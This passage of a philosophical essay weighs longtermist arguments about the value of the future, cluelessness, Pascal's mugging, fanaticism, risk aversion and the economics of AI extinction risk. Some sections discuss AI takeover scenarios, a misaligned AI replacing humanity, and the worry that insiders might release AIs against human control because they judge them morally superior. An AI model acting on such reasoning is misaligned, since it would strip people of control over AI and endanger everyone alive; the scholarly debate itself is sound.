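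Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, weighs many of the same considerations and is more pessimistic. He adds that a ruler could create suffering minds to threaten rivals, and that misery may be simpler to produce than happiness. He also doubts that wealth makes people much happier, because a long-running American survey has found little change in happiness since 1972. Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, and almost none were highly positive. These percentages aren't probabilities that the future will be bad, and he warns readers not to trust them much. He still concludes that longtermists should move some of their money from preventing extinction to improving whatever future there is.

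The argument from what people want seems better than the extrapolation from today's farms, because a civilisation able to settle other stars would have little need to raise chickens for food. But that argument is much less reassuring about minds that nobody thinks to care about, and those could be the majority.

### If nobody can tell

Perhaps there is no way to make such an estimate. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, collects evidence that forecasts become useless long before the times that matter here. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions were little better than chance five years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because predicting a discovery would require already having made it.

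The preprint then considers the case where we are completely ignorant about whether the far future will be good or bad. It treats good and bad futures of the same size as equally likely, so they cancel out and the far future has an expected value of zero. It compares two bets. A coin flip that wins or loses a billion dollars is worth nothing on average. A draw that wins $10 nine times out of ten, and otherwise loses $10, is worth $8 on average. The smaller bet is better because we know it is more likely to win than lose.

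On this assumption, preventing extinction still saves the people the catastrophe would have killed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation for pandemics counted 10¹⁶ years of life. If only the eight billion people now alive count, and each has 50 years left, the total is 4 × 10¹¹. Each year of life saved then costs 25,000 times as much, so an estimate of $18 becomes $450,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is cheaper on five of the six estimates in the preprint.

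But the result is extremely fragile. *Axiological Cluelessness* also calculates that if the chance of the saved years being mostly good is 50.1% instead of 50%, pandemic spending beats the charities on four of the six. A simplified version shows why. If all 10¹⁶ years are either good or equally bad, a 50.1% chance that they are good makes them worth

(50.1% − 49.9%) × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹³ good years,

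which is 50 times the value of saving everyone alive today.

The case for the charities therefore depends on the odds being almost exactly even. The evidence about forecasting shows that nobody can describe the society of the year one million, but it gives no reason to think that society is exactly as likely to be miserable as happy. People's general preference for happiness is some reason to think it isn't. Defenders of present sacrifice also can't simply assume a 50.1% chance of a good future. Someone whose credence in a good future runs from 45% to 55% gets expected values from a loss of 10¹⁵ good years to a gain of 10¹⁵, and being certain that extinction is permanent doesn't narrow that range.

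### Keeping options open

One response to this uncertainty is to survive first and decide later. If our descendants find that their civilisation does more harm than good, they can change course, but nobody can reverse extinction. On this argument, even someone with no idea whether the future will be good should want to keep it possible.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine one version of this, the option of deciding later not to settle space. To use it, our descendants would have to understand the question better than we do, care enough about the answer to give up enormous wealth, and coordinate well enough that nobody set off anyway. Modest progress on each of these might achieve nothing, because people who fell just short would still not use the option.

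The value of being able to decide against settling space also depends on who would decide. People good enough to forgo settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly decently, while those who would build something monstrous are the least likely to stop. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that the option not to settle adds only 0.07.

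In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a future worth −1,000, survival was worth −120. If the rulers of half the bad futures ended them early enough to bring their value to zero, survival would still be worth −20. Rulers would have to end more than 60% of the bad futures this way for survival to be worthwhile. If they ended only a tenth, which seems more realistic if they are mostly callous, survival would be worth −100.

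Some bad futures may also be impossible to correct. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian government that develops superintelligence well before anyone else. The government could use AI police and an AI army to make rebellion hopeless. Its leader could then hand power to an AI with the same goals, which could copy itself and would never grow old. Humanity would survive, but only the ruler would have any options left.

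*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the hope that any reasonably decent civilisation will in time discover what is good and pursue it. One argument is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good should eventually direct most of their wealth. The paper's reply is that rich people may be mistaken about what is good and spend the wealth on endless temples. A dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart.

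Preventing extinction can close off options. The paper gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make civilisation 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If survival without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99% × 100 = 99, and accepting it gives 95. Someone who wants to keep options open should be wary of accepting, and has as much reason to support measures that postpone irreversible decisions, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. An agreement to slow AI could both reduce the risk of extinction and keep options open, but only if the body enforcing it could later be made to give up its power.

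### When AI systems outlive humanity

If an asteroid impact killed everyone, the Earth might have no civilisation for many millions of years, or ever again. Human extinction would be just as permanent if a superintelligence caused it, but the superintelligence would remain and might go on to build the kind of vast civilisation that Greaves and MacAskill expect in many takeover scenarios.

This matters for the argument about delay. Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed assumes that a catastrophe loses the whole value of the future. Let H be the value of the future that humans would create and A the value of the one that the AI would create after destroying them. Lowering the chance of extinction by r then has a long-run benefit of

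r × (H − A)

in addition to the lives it saves today. If A is zero, this is the original argument. If A is as large as H, the long-run benefit disappears. Extinction would still kill eight billion people, which is a terrible loss but not an astronomical one, and the deaths that a delay would cause by postponing new medicines are no longer negligible beside it. Some effective altruists conclude that people who defend long delays by appealing to the size of the future are really giving special importance to the human species, and not just to welfare.

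For this argument to work, the critic has to show that A is at least as large as H, or that we can't tell which is larger. Showing that an AI civilisation would have some value, or even a lot, isn't enough. If the human future would contain 10¹⁴ good lives and the AI's would be 99% as good, the difference is still 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the present population. With DiGiovanni's figures for AI control, we can't tell which is larger, because his range of values for a rogue AI's future overlaps with his range for a benevolent human one.

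One reply is that the AI might feel nothing, and a galaxy of machines without experiences would contain no welfare, however intelligent they were. Many longtermists can't easily give this reply. Greaves and MacAskill include digital minds in their largest population estimates because leading theories of consciousness allow for them. They also use "human" to cover non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Someone who counts 10⁴⁵ digital lives as a reason to protect humanity can't assume that an AI's digital minds would have no experiences.

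Doubt about consciousness does lower the expected value of the AI's civilisation, though. If there is a 50% chance that nothing in it would be conscious, it would have to be twice as good as a human civilisation in the case where it was conscious to have the same expected value. That is possible, because digital minds might be capable of far more happiness than we are. But a human civilisation could create such minds too, so this possibility raises the expected value of both.

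The other reply is that an AI that killed its makers would presumably be pursuing something other than general happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a misaligned AI to create digital minds because they are useful, without caring how they feel. Both think nearly every moral view would prefer a future guided by human values. This seems right. Someone who wants a universe full of happy AIs has as much reason as anyone to solve the alignment problem first, since an AI with arbitrary goals would produce happy minds only by luck. The reply is weaker when an AI has good values but people refuse to trust it with power.

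How much would be lost also depends on what we want to preserve. Mogensen notes that some philosophers value humanity itself as something that already exists and deserves to last, much as people value an old building or a language. On that view, our successors would have to resemble us to preserve what matters. Others care more about which values govern the future, and could accept very strange descendants as long as they became strange for good reasons. Both groups might accept successors who were computer copies of human minds and lived much as we do, though probably neither would accept an AI that seized power by killing everyone.

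The possibility of AI successors also strengthens the case for AI safety in one respect. If the human future would be bad, saving humanity from an asteroid does harm, but saving it from AI may still do good because the AI's future could be worse. For someone who values the human future at −10 and the AI's at −50, preventing the takeover is a gain of 40. Greaves and MacAskill likewise argue that work on AI safety is worthwhile even if civilisation is, on the whole, not worth continuing. Pessimism about humanity therefore weakens the case for AI safety less than the case for finding asteroids, while optimism about machines weakens the case for AI safety more.

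### Hendrycks's warning

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns against accepting human extinction for the sake of AI welfare. Total utilitarianism counts happiness equally whoever feels it. If AIs could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, it would be better, on this theory, to give them the electricity, even if people went without.

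Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise that gives them 99.99% of all resources and leaves humans the rest. He thinks the compromise shows which side utilitarians would take if they had to choose. The expected-value argument leads to the same conclusion, because the multiplication that makes a tiny cut in extinction risk worth a large sacrifice can also justify human extinction. Suppose that guaranteeing human survival would mean giving up 1% of an AI civilisation with 10¹⁴ happy lives. That is 10¹² lives, so a total utilitarian who believed the figures should let eight billion people die.

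Hendrycks's main concern is that people who think this way are building AI. He reports an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's guesses, not survey results. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the prominent figures he names want humanity to die out, but he fears that some would risk it. For example, if voters chose to keep AI under human control, a utilitarian who thought the AIs had better values might be tempted to release them. He calls this an insider threat and wants the American government eventually to block such influence within AI companies.

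An appalling implication is a reason to doubt a theory, but it doesn't show that the welfare of AIs is unimportant. The implication also depends on claims that a utilitarian can reject: that the AIs would be conscious, that their lives would go well, and that humans and happy AIs could not share the future. Someone unsure about any of these has a good reason to wait, because people who survive can still create happy AIs later. The argument about keeping options open is stronger here than it was for space settlement, because the people who would use the option are the ones who now want to create such AIs.

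Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. Parents may then put their own children before strangers, and humans may put humanity before machines. The worries are that the same rule might excuse caring less about foreigners, and that it removes much of the original case for present sacrifice. People living a million years from now are presumably connected to us only faintly, so their welfare would count for little, however many of them there were. Anyone who gives up impartiality to rule out replacement by AI can still object strongly to the deaths of everyone alive, but can no longer justify present sacrifice by multiplying a small reduction in risk by 10²⁴ future lives.

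## Tiny probabilities and aversion to risk

Someone can care equally about everyone who will ever live and still refuse to value a small reduction in risk by multiplying it by 10²⁴ lives. The rule of maximizing expected value is least convincing when the chance of success is tiny and the possible benefit is enormous.

### Two different probabilities

The chance that AI causes extinction may be several percent or more, according to many of the researchers quoted earlier, but the chance that a particular sacrifice prevents extinction can still be minute. Critics who call AI safety a bet on a tiny probability often confuse the two.

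Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of well-targeted spending prevents 1% of such catastrophes. That spending then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that smaller sums lower the risk proportionally less, and that 10,000 safety workers together lower it by one percentage point over their careers.

| Who acts | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
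|---|---|---|
| A donor giving $100 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| A donor giving $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| One of the 10,000 safety workers | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| A government spending $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| A government whose law cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

Nobody has measured these effects, so the table only illustrates how far apart the probabilities can be. The danger is the same in every row, but the chance of making a difference varies by a factor of 100 million. The donors have to decide whether it matters that they will almost certainly change nothing.

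### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made it worth believing in God. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines him meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to pay back far more the next day. Pascal refuses. He thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres back, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000.

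The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. Because he maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

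The case illustrates fanaticism, the implication that a tiny probability of an enormous good can outweigh any certain modest good. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can name a finite prize big enough to make up for it.

Pascal could escape by letting his confidence fall as fast as the promises grow, much as Chappell does with strangers who offer astronomical rewards. That is a good answer to someone who invents the size of the prize, but it helps less when the size comes from astronomy. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague will soon kill everyone unless he buys the stranger a £2 pint. The brewery also makes vaccines, and the sale would let it pay its electricity bill. The descendant puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would then stop it at one in a million.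 If ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's estimate for a humanity that never leaves the Earth, buying the pint saves ten of them in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. Even a 99% discount for that risk leaves a tenth of a life, whereas £2 spent on bednets saves less than a thousandth of one.

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference article for effective altruists, replies that work on existential risk is no more a mugging than voting is. A single vote is also very unlikely to be decisive, yet few people think voters are being fooled. The comparison shows that a small probability doesn't make an act foolish. But people know how votes produce a result, and they can estimate the chance of a tie from past elections. The descendant's one in a quadrillion is a guess about a story he has no reason to believe. A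 donor to AI safety falls in between, with a plausible account of how the money might help but no record of catastrophes prevented.

### A chain of gambles

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every rule that avoids fanaticism has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but has a 99.9% probability of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

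| Exchanges | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹,⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

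There are only three ways to respond. The first is to say that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize could make up for the slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timid. The second is to accept that a big enough prize always makes up for the fall, so that each ticket in some such chain is better than the one before. It seems to follow that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up a sure thing for an almost hopeless gamble. They call this view reckless, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who denies this can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the final one, but their preferences then don't form a ranking.

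Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept, although it initially seems the most sensible of these options. One way to be timid is to hold that the value of an outcome has an upper limit. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to that limit, and a timid person will get either those years or an hour of misery, depending on a fair coin toss. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years in return for one extra second of misery if they lose. The timid person may have to refuse, because the extra years add almost no value to a prize already so near the limit.

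An upper limit also makes the value of present acts depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe would already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Recklessness has strange consequences too. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and save two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Whatever number of lives the game saved, a reckless person would give up that result to play again, even though the game can't be better than itself.

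### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) accepts the reckless side of the paradox in *In defense of fanaticism*. He describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Even if the research has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives, expected value favours it. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but thinks the alternatives are worse. Like Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

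He also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These studies are good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly, but they don't show whether people would overvalue or undervalue a small chance of an enormous prize.

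Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives an argument that relies less on strange prizes. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat can certainly reach the small island, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, and there is time for only one trip. Imagine that nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each then has a 1/5 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island, and a

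4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15

chance if it heads for the large one. Since 4/15 is more than 1/5, everyone has a better chance if the boat tries to reach the large island. Kowalczyk argues that finding out who is where shouldn't change the answer, because it doesn't matter which people survive. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero, however small, if the large island has enough people on it.

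The argument applies only to people who need rescuing, so it doesn't cover creating lives in the distant future. But AI threatens everyone now alive, and a small cut in that risk gives each of them a slightly better chance of survival. Kowalczyk's reasoning therefore supports the donors in the table better than it supports anyone who counts 10²⁴ future people.

Someone can accept fanaticism in principle and still distrust almost every fanatical recommendation in practice, because a tiny error in the probability can change which option is better. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, for an expected benefit of 1.25 lives. If the expert's estimate could be wrong by just one in 100 quadrillion, the true expected benefit could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so the donor can't tell whether the gamble beats saving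 one life for certain.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. If the threshold were one in a billion, Pascal would not give the mugger his wallet. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that people can describe almost any outcome in enough detail to push its probability below the threshold. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored them all would think the ten years worthless.

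One repair to the rule is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This version still treats tiny differences in probability near the threshold as enormously important. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating one good life that is just above it.

The repaired rule blocks the mugger, but it doesn't obviously block donations to AI safety. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a $10,000 donation raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.000001%. The increase is tiny, but neither survival nor extinction is improbable, so the rule doesn't discard either. It may discard the most extravagant futures. A threshold of one in a thousand, for example, would exclude the 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with 10³⁶ people, which supplied so much of the expected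 value earlier.

Many people have a different rule in mind, which is to ignore any act that is too unlikely to make a difference. That rule excludes the donation, but it fails when many people face the same choice. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a million people each consider giving $10,000. Each gift lowers the risk by one in 100 million, so each person ignores it and keeps the money. If the effects add up, the gifts together would have lowered the risk by one percentage point. A government deciding whether to spend the same $10 billion would count that reduction in full. The same rule could lead every voter in a large election to stay at home.

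Donors could avoid this by applying the threshold to their group's combined actions, but they would then need to know which group counts. Balfour's pub customer, for example, could imagine a quadrillion people buying pints. A sensible limit is to count only people who are likely to contribute to the same project. This preserves the argument for joining a large, established effort, but leaves someone working alone on an obscure idea below the threshold.

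### When there is no expected value

These disputes assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, published in 2026, argues that it may not. He starts with a coin game known as the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the result is worth 2ⁿ/n, as a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

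1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum approaches 0.69 if the terms are added in this order. It approaches 0.35 if two losses follow every gain, and other orders can produce any other total. Since there is no reason to prefer one order over another, the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks the real future may be similar. Suppose humanity spreads into separate clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually carries out of one another's reach. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. If a cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, very long and populous futures are improbable, but not improbable enough to keep their contribution to expected value finite. In his simplified model, the chance of a future worth about v shrinks in proportion to 1/v^1.5 as v grows. Multiplying by v leaves 1/√v, and adding that up over ever larger values gives a total that grows without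 limit. Terrible futures give a negative total that also grows without limit, so the expected value is undefined.

Schwitzgebel's similar problem came from acts with infinitely many effects. Here every possible future is finite, so ignoring infinities doesn't help. Doubting the model doesn't help either, because the overall expected value is undefined if there is any probability above zero that the model is right. Anyone who relies on expected value alone couldn't even say that two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the future are equally good.

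Giving up neutrality about risk can make the sum well defined. A person who is averse to risk among good outcomes and drawn to it among bad ones gives less weight to both very large gains and very large losses. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value with what he calls Invariant Value Theory. This method lines up an act's possible futures from worst to best, removes the same small share from each end and averages the rest, then repeats this with smaller and smaller shares. If the average settles towards a number, that number is the act's value. An extended version compares two acts by applying the same method to the differences between their futures, pairing those that hold the same place in each line, such as the two middle ones.

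The method gives sensible answers in simple cases. Saving a child is better than doing nothing if the distant future is equally uncertain either way. Reducing extinction risk is good if the future leans towards good outcomes, bad if it leans towards bad ones, and neutral if the two balance exactly. Wilkinson admits that the method breaks a standard principle of rational choice, since mixing each of two options with the same third option can change which is better. He replies that no method can keep that principle without giving up others that are just as plausible.

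A more troubling result is that, if the future leans towards good outcomes, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people now alive, however large. This makes doubts about whether an act raises or lowers extinction risk far more serious, because even a tiny increase in that risk would outweigh any finite good the act did. Wilkinson accepts that realistic models of the future may be too complicated even for his theory.

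Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people may set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. That seems reasonable for the devil's tickets. But someone who sets the theory aside there can't cite it to show that 10²⁴ future lives justify a large sacrifice today.

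### Can caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that aversion to risk could favour extinction over survival, because survival makes a very bad future possible as well as a very good one. He compares a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, with a Quiet End Foundation, which raises the chance of a peaceful and painless extinction by the same amount.

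Pettigrew uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to an act's worse outcomes. A birdwatcher who follows it might choose a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species over one with a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none, even if she enjoys each new species equally. In the version below, the best future's weight is its probability raised to the power of 1.5. To get the worst future's weight, we raise the chance of avoiding it to the same power and subtract the result from one. With these weights, she would take 36 species for certain over the gamble.

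| Future | Value, in very happy years of life | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the long happy future adds 10¹⁴ and the long miserable one subtracts 10¹². With the risk-averse weights, the happy future adds about 3 × 10¹¹ and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the risk-averse rule ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

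Pettigrew extends this to people who aren't averse to risk themselves. He imagines a climber who is leading seven others on the same rope and can't ask them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If three of the eight would rather turn back, he thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on. He concludes that when our choices could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, and many future people will probably be cautious. He doesn't urge anyone to fund extinction, and he leaves open whether we should change our view of extinction or of the argument's assumptions.

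The result depends heavily on how unlikely the long happy future is. Suppose it has a 1% chance and the long miserable one 0.01%, keeping the ratio between them the same. The risk-averse weights are then 0.1% and 0.015%, and the rule favours preventing extinction. With this degree of risk aversion, the ranking reverses once the chance of a long happy future rises above about one in 10,000. For a more cautious person, who squares the probabilities, it reverses at about 1%. Many longtermists would put the chance that high, but a pessimist who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries might not.

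In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) also reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case. This duty doesn't require giving extra weight to cautious people in general. They add that present choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. A risky policy could create cautious people who would have preferred a safer one, while the safer policy would create bold people who would have preferred the risky one. If we judged each policy by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it, we would then have to condemn both.

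Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a long, miserable future should work to prevent it directly, such as by opposing permanent dictatorship. However risk-averse people are, making a miserable future happy or mediocre is better than replacing it with extinction. A quiet, painless extinction is also unrealistic. A voluntary end to childbearing would need everyone's cooperation, and the realistic alternatives, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a much worse world. If a misaligned AI might keep people alive in misery, risk aversion is a strong reason to support AI safety.

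Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that Buchak's rule can weaken the case for keeping options open. They describe two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and otherwise both become dystopias. A cautious person who squares the probabilities would prefer both planets to be lifeless. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it reach the other planet and end life there too. If a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting therefore ranks lower under the rule, even though only waiting could remove the risk on the other planet. This is a reason to distrust the rule itself, at least for irreversible decisions.

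### Governments and leading developers

A leading AI developer or a major government doesn't usually face the donor's problem. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of building the first superintelligence, which would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and that a safety measure would cut that risk by a tenth. The measure lowers the overall risk by

30% × 10% × 10% = 0.3%,

or about one in 330. That is worth 24 million present lives in expectation. Nobody needs to accept fanaticism to take such a chance seriously, since people routinely pay to prevent less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people.

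Powerful actors don't always have large effects, and a short delay by one company might change very little. It can also be unclear whether an action would raise or lower the risk. If a law has a 20% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point and a 15% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points on average, or one in 2,000. That is still far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but it is hard to know that the chances are 20% and 15% rather than the reverse.

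However, the estimated value of the future can still depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney's calculation relied on a one-in-a-million chance that humanity expands into space and becomes very stable. A law that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point therefore has only a one-in-100-million chance of securing that future. A government can defend the law without taking a position on fanaticism, because the law would save 80 million present lives in expectation. But if the government demands a much larger sacrifice for the sake of 10²⁴ future people, it may be asking its citizens to bet on odds as long as those facing the donor with $10,000.

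## How much sacrifice the argument can justify now

A government can avoid betting on the distant future by counting only people alive today. The stakes are then much smaller, and how much sacrifice is justified depends on what those people could gain from AI as well as what they could lose.

Bostrom (2003) estimates in "Astronomical Waste" that if nobody alive today lives to see humanity settle space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the world's six billion lives, or 240 billion years in all. He calls that a large disaster, but in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. On a person-affecting view, extinction risk is therefore very important but doesn't take priority over everything else.

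The answer changes if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. These people might gain an enormous amount of extra life, which is a strong reason to avoid extinction. But it is also a reason to develop the technology quickly, because they must still be alive when it arrives.

### What a government would pay

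Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of roughly this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

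Suppose the US government considers spending $1 billion on AI safety and counts only the benefit to the country's 340 million residents. If it values each life at $10 million, the spending must prevent 100 deaths in expectation to break even, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about such spending implies a much larger reduction, 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 10%. That would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. Even if the money does only a thousandth as much good as they assume, the benefit is more than three times the cost.

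Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already supports much more government spending against catastrophes without appealing to longtermism, so taxpayers who don't care about the far future can accept their argument.

The same price gives absurd results for large risks. It implies that removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth $1 million to each American, or $340 trillion in total, more than ten times the country's annual output. People will pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk because they hardly miss the money, but they can't pay at that rate to avoid large risks. To work out how much of its income a society should give up, economists need a model of how much people value extra income.

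### Riches against survival

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modeled a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to the summary in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner should accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. In 2025 Jones studied how much society should spend to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner also try to calculate this amount in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026).

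Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who acts for everyone and chooses between two futures. Without transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people), consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over the most important decisions, and consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year if the AI's goals fit human interests. If they don't, everyone dies at once. The planner counts future generations but discounts the future, by 3% a year in the main case, so everything after the first century makes up only about 5% of the total.

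The value of consumption C at any moment is

(C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1 or less, people's welfare can grow without limit as they get richer. If θ is above 1, it can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). The choice of θ almost decides the answer.

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% |
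| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, because most studies of how people respond to risk put θ above 1. They also calculate that if extinction were certain to follow transformative AI eventually, the planner should accept the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

For comparison, they break the danger into four steps. Transformative AI must arrive and take over, and its goals must either be wrong from the start or go wrong later with nobody able to correct them. If each step has a 50% chance once it is reached, the total risk of catastrophe is about 19%, nearly 70 times the 0.28% that the planner would accept.

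The drop from 45% to 0.28% deserves suspicion, though. The results correspond to a present level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, where subsistence is the level at which life in the model is worth nothing. With θ at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the welfare any amount of wealth could give them, so AI could add almost nothing to their welfare. If people today consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would make a risk of about 6% acceptable. At ten times subsistence, the acceptable risk would be about 20%.

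Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption society should give up to make AI completely safe. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is more plausible because the economy in their model grows by 30% a year and would make up the loss in about seven years. If the chance of immediate extinction is only 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, complete safety is still worth about a quarter of consumption.

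These figures are the most that society should pay for safety, not estimates of what safety costs. Growiec and Prettner compare them with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since, but the gap is so wide that they would still be right that the world spends too little even if their model had large errors, provided that more money makes AI safer.

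Their main calculation leaves out the lives that AI might save. They accept that including lower death rates would favour taking the risk.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom puts those lives at the centre of his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient may sensibly accept a high chance of dying on the operating table if their disease will soon kill them anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will probably die within decades. A well-aligned superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease.

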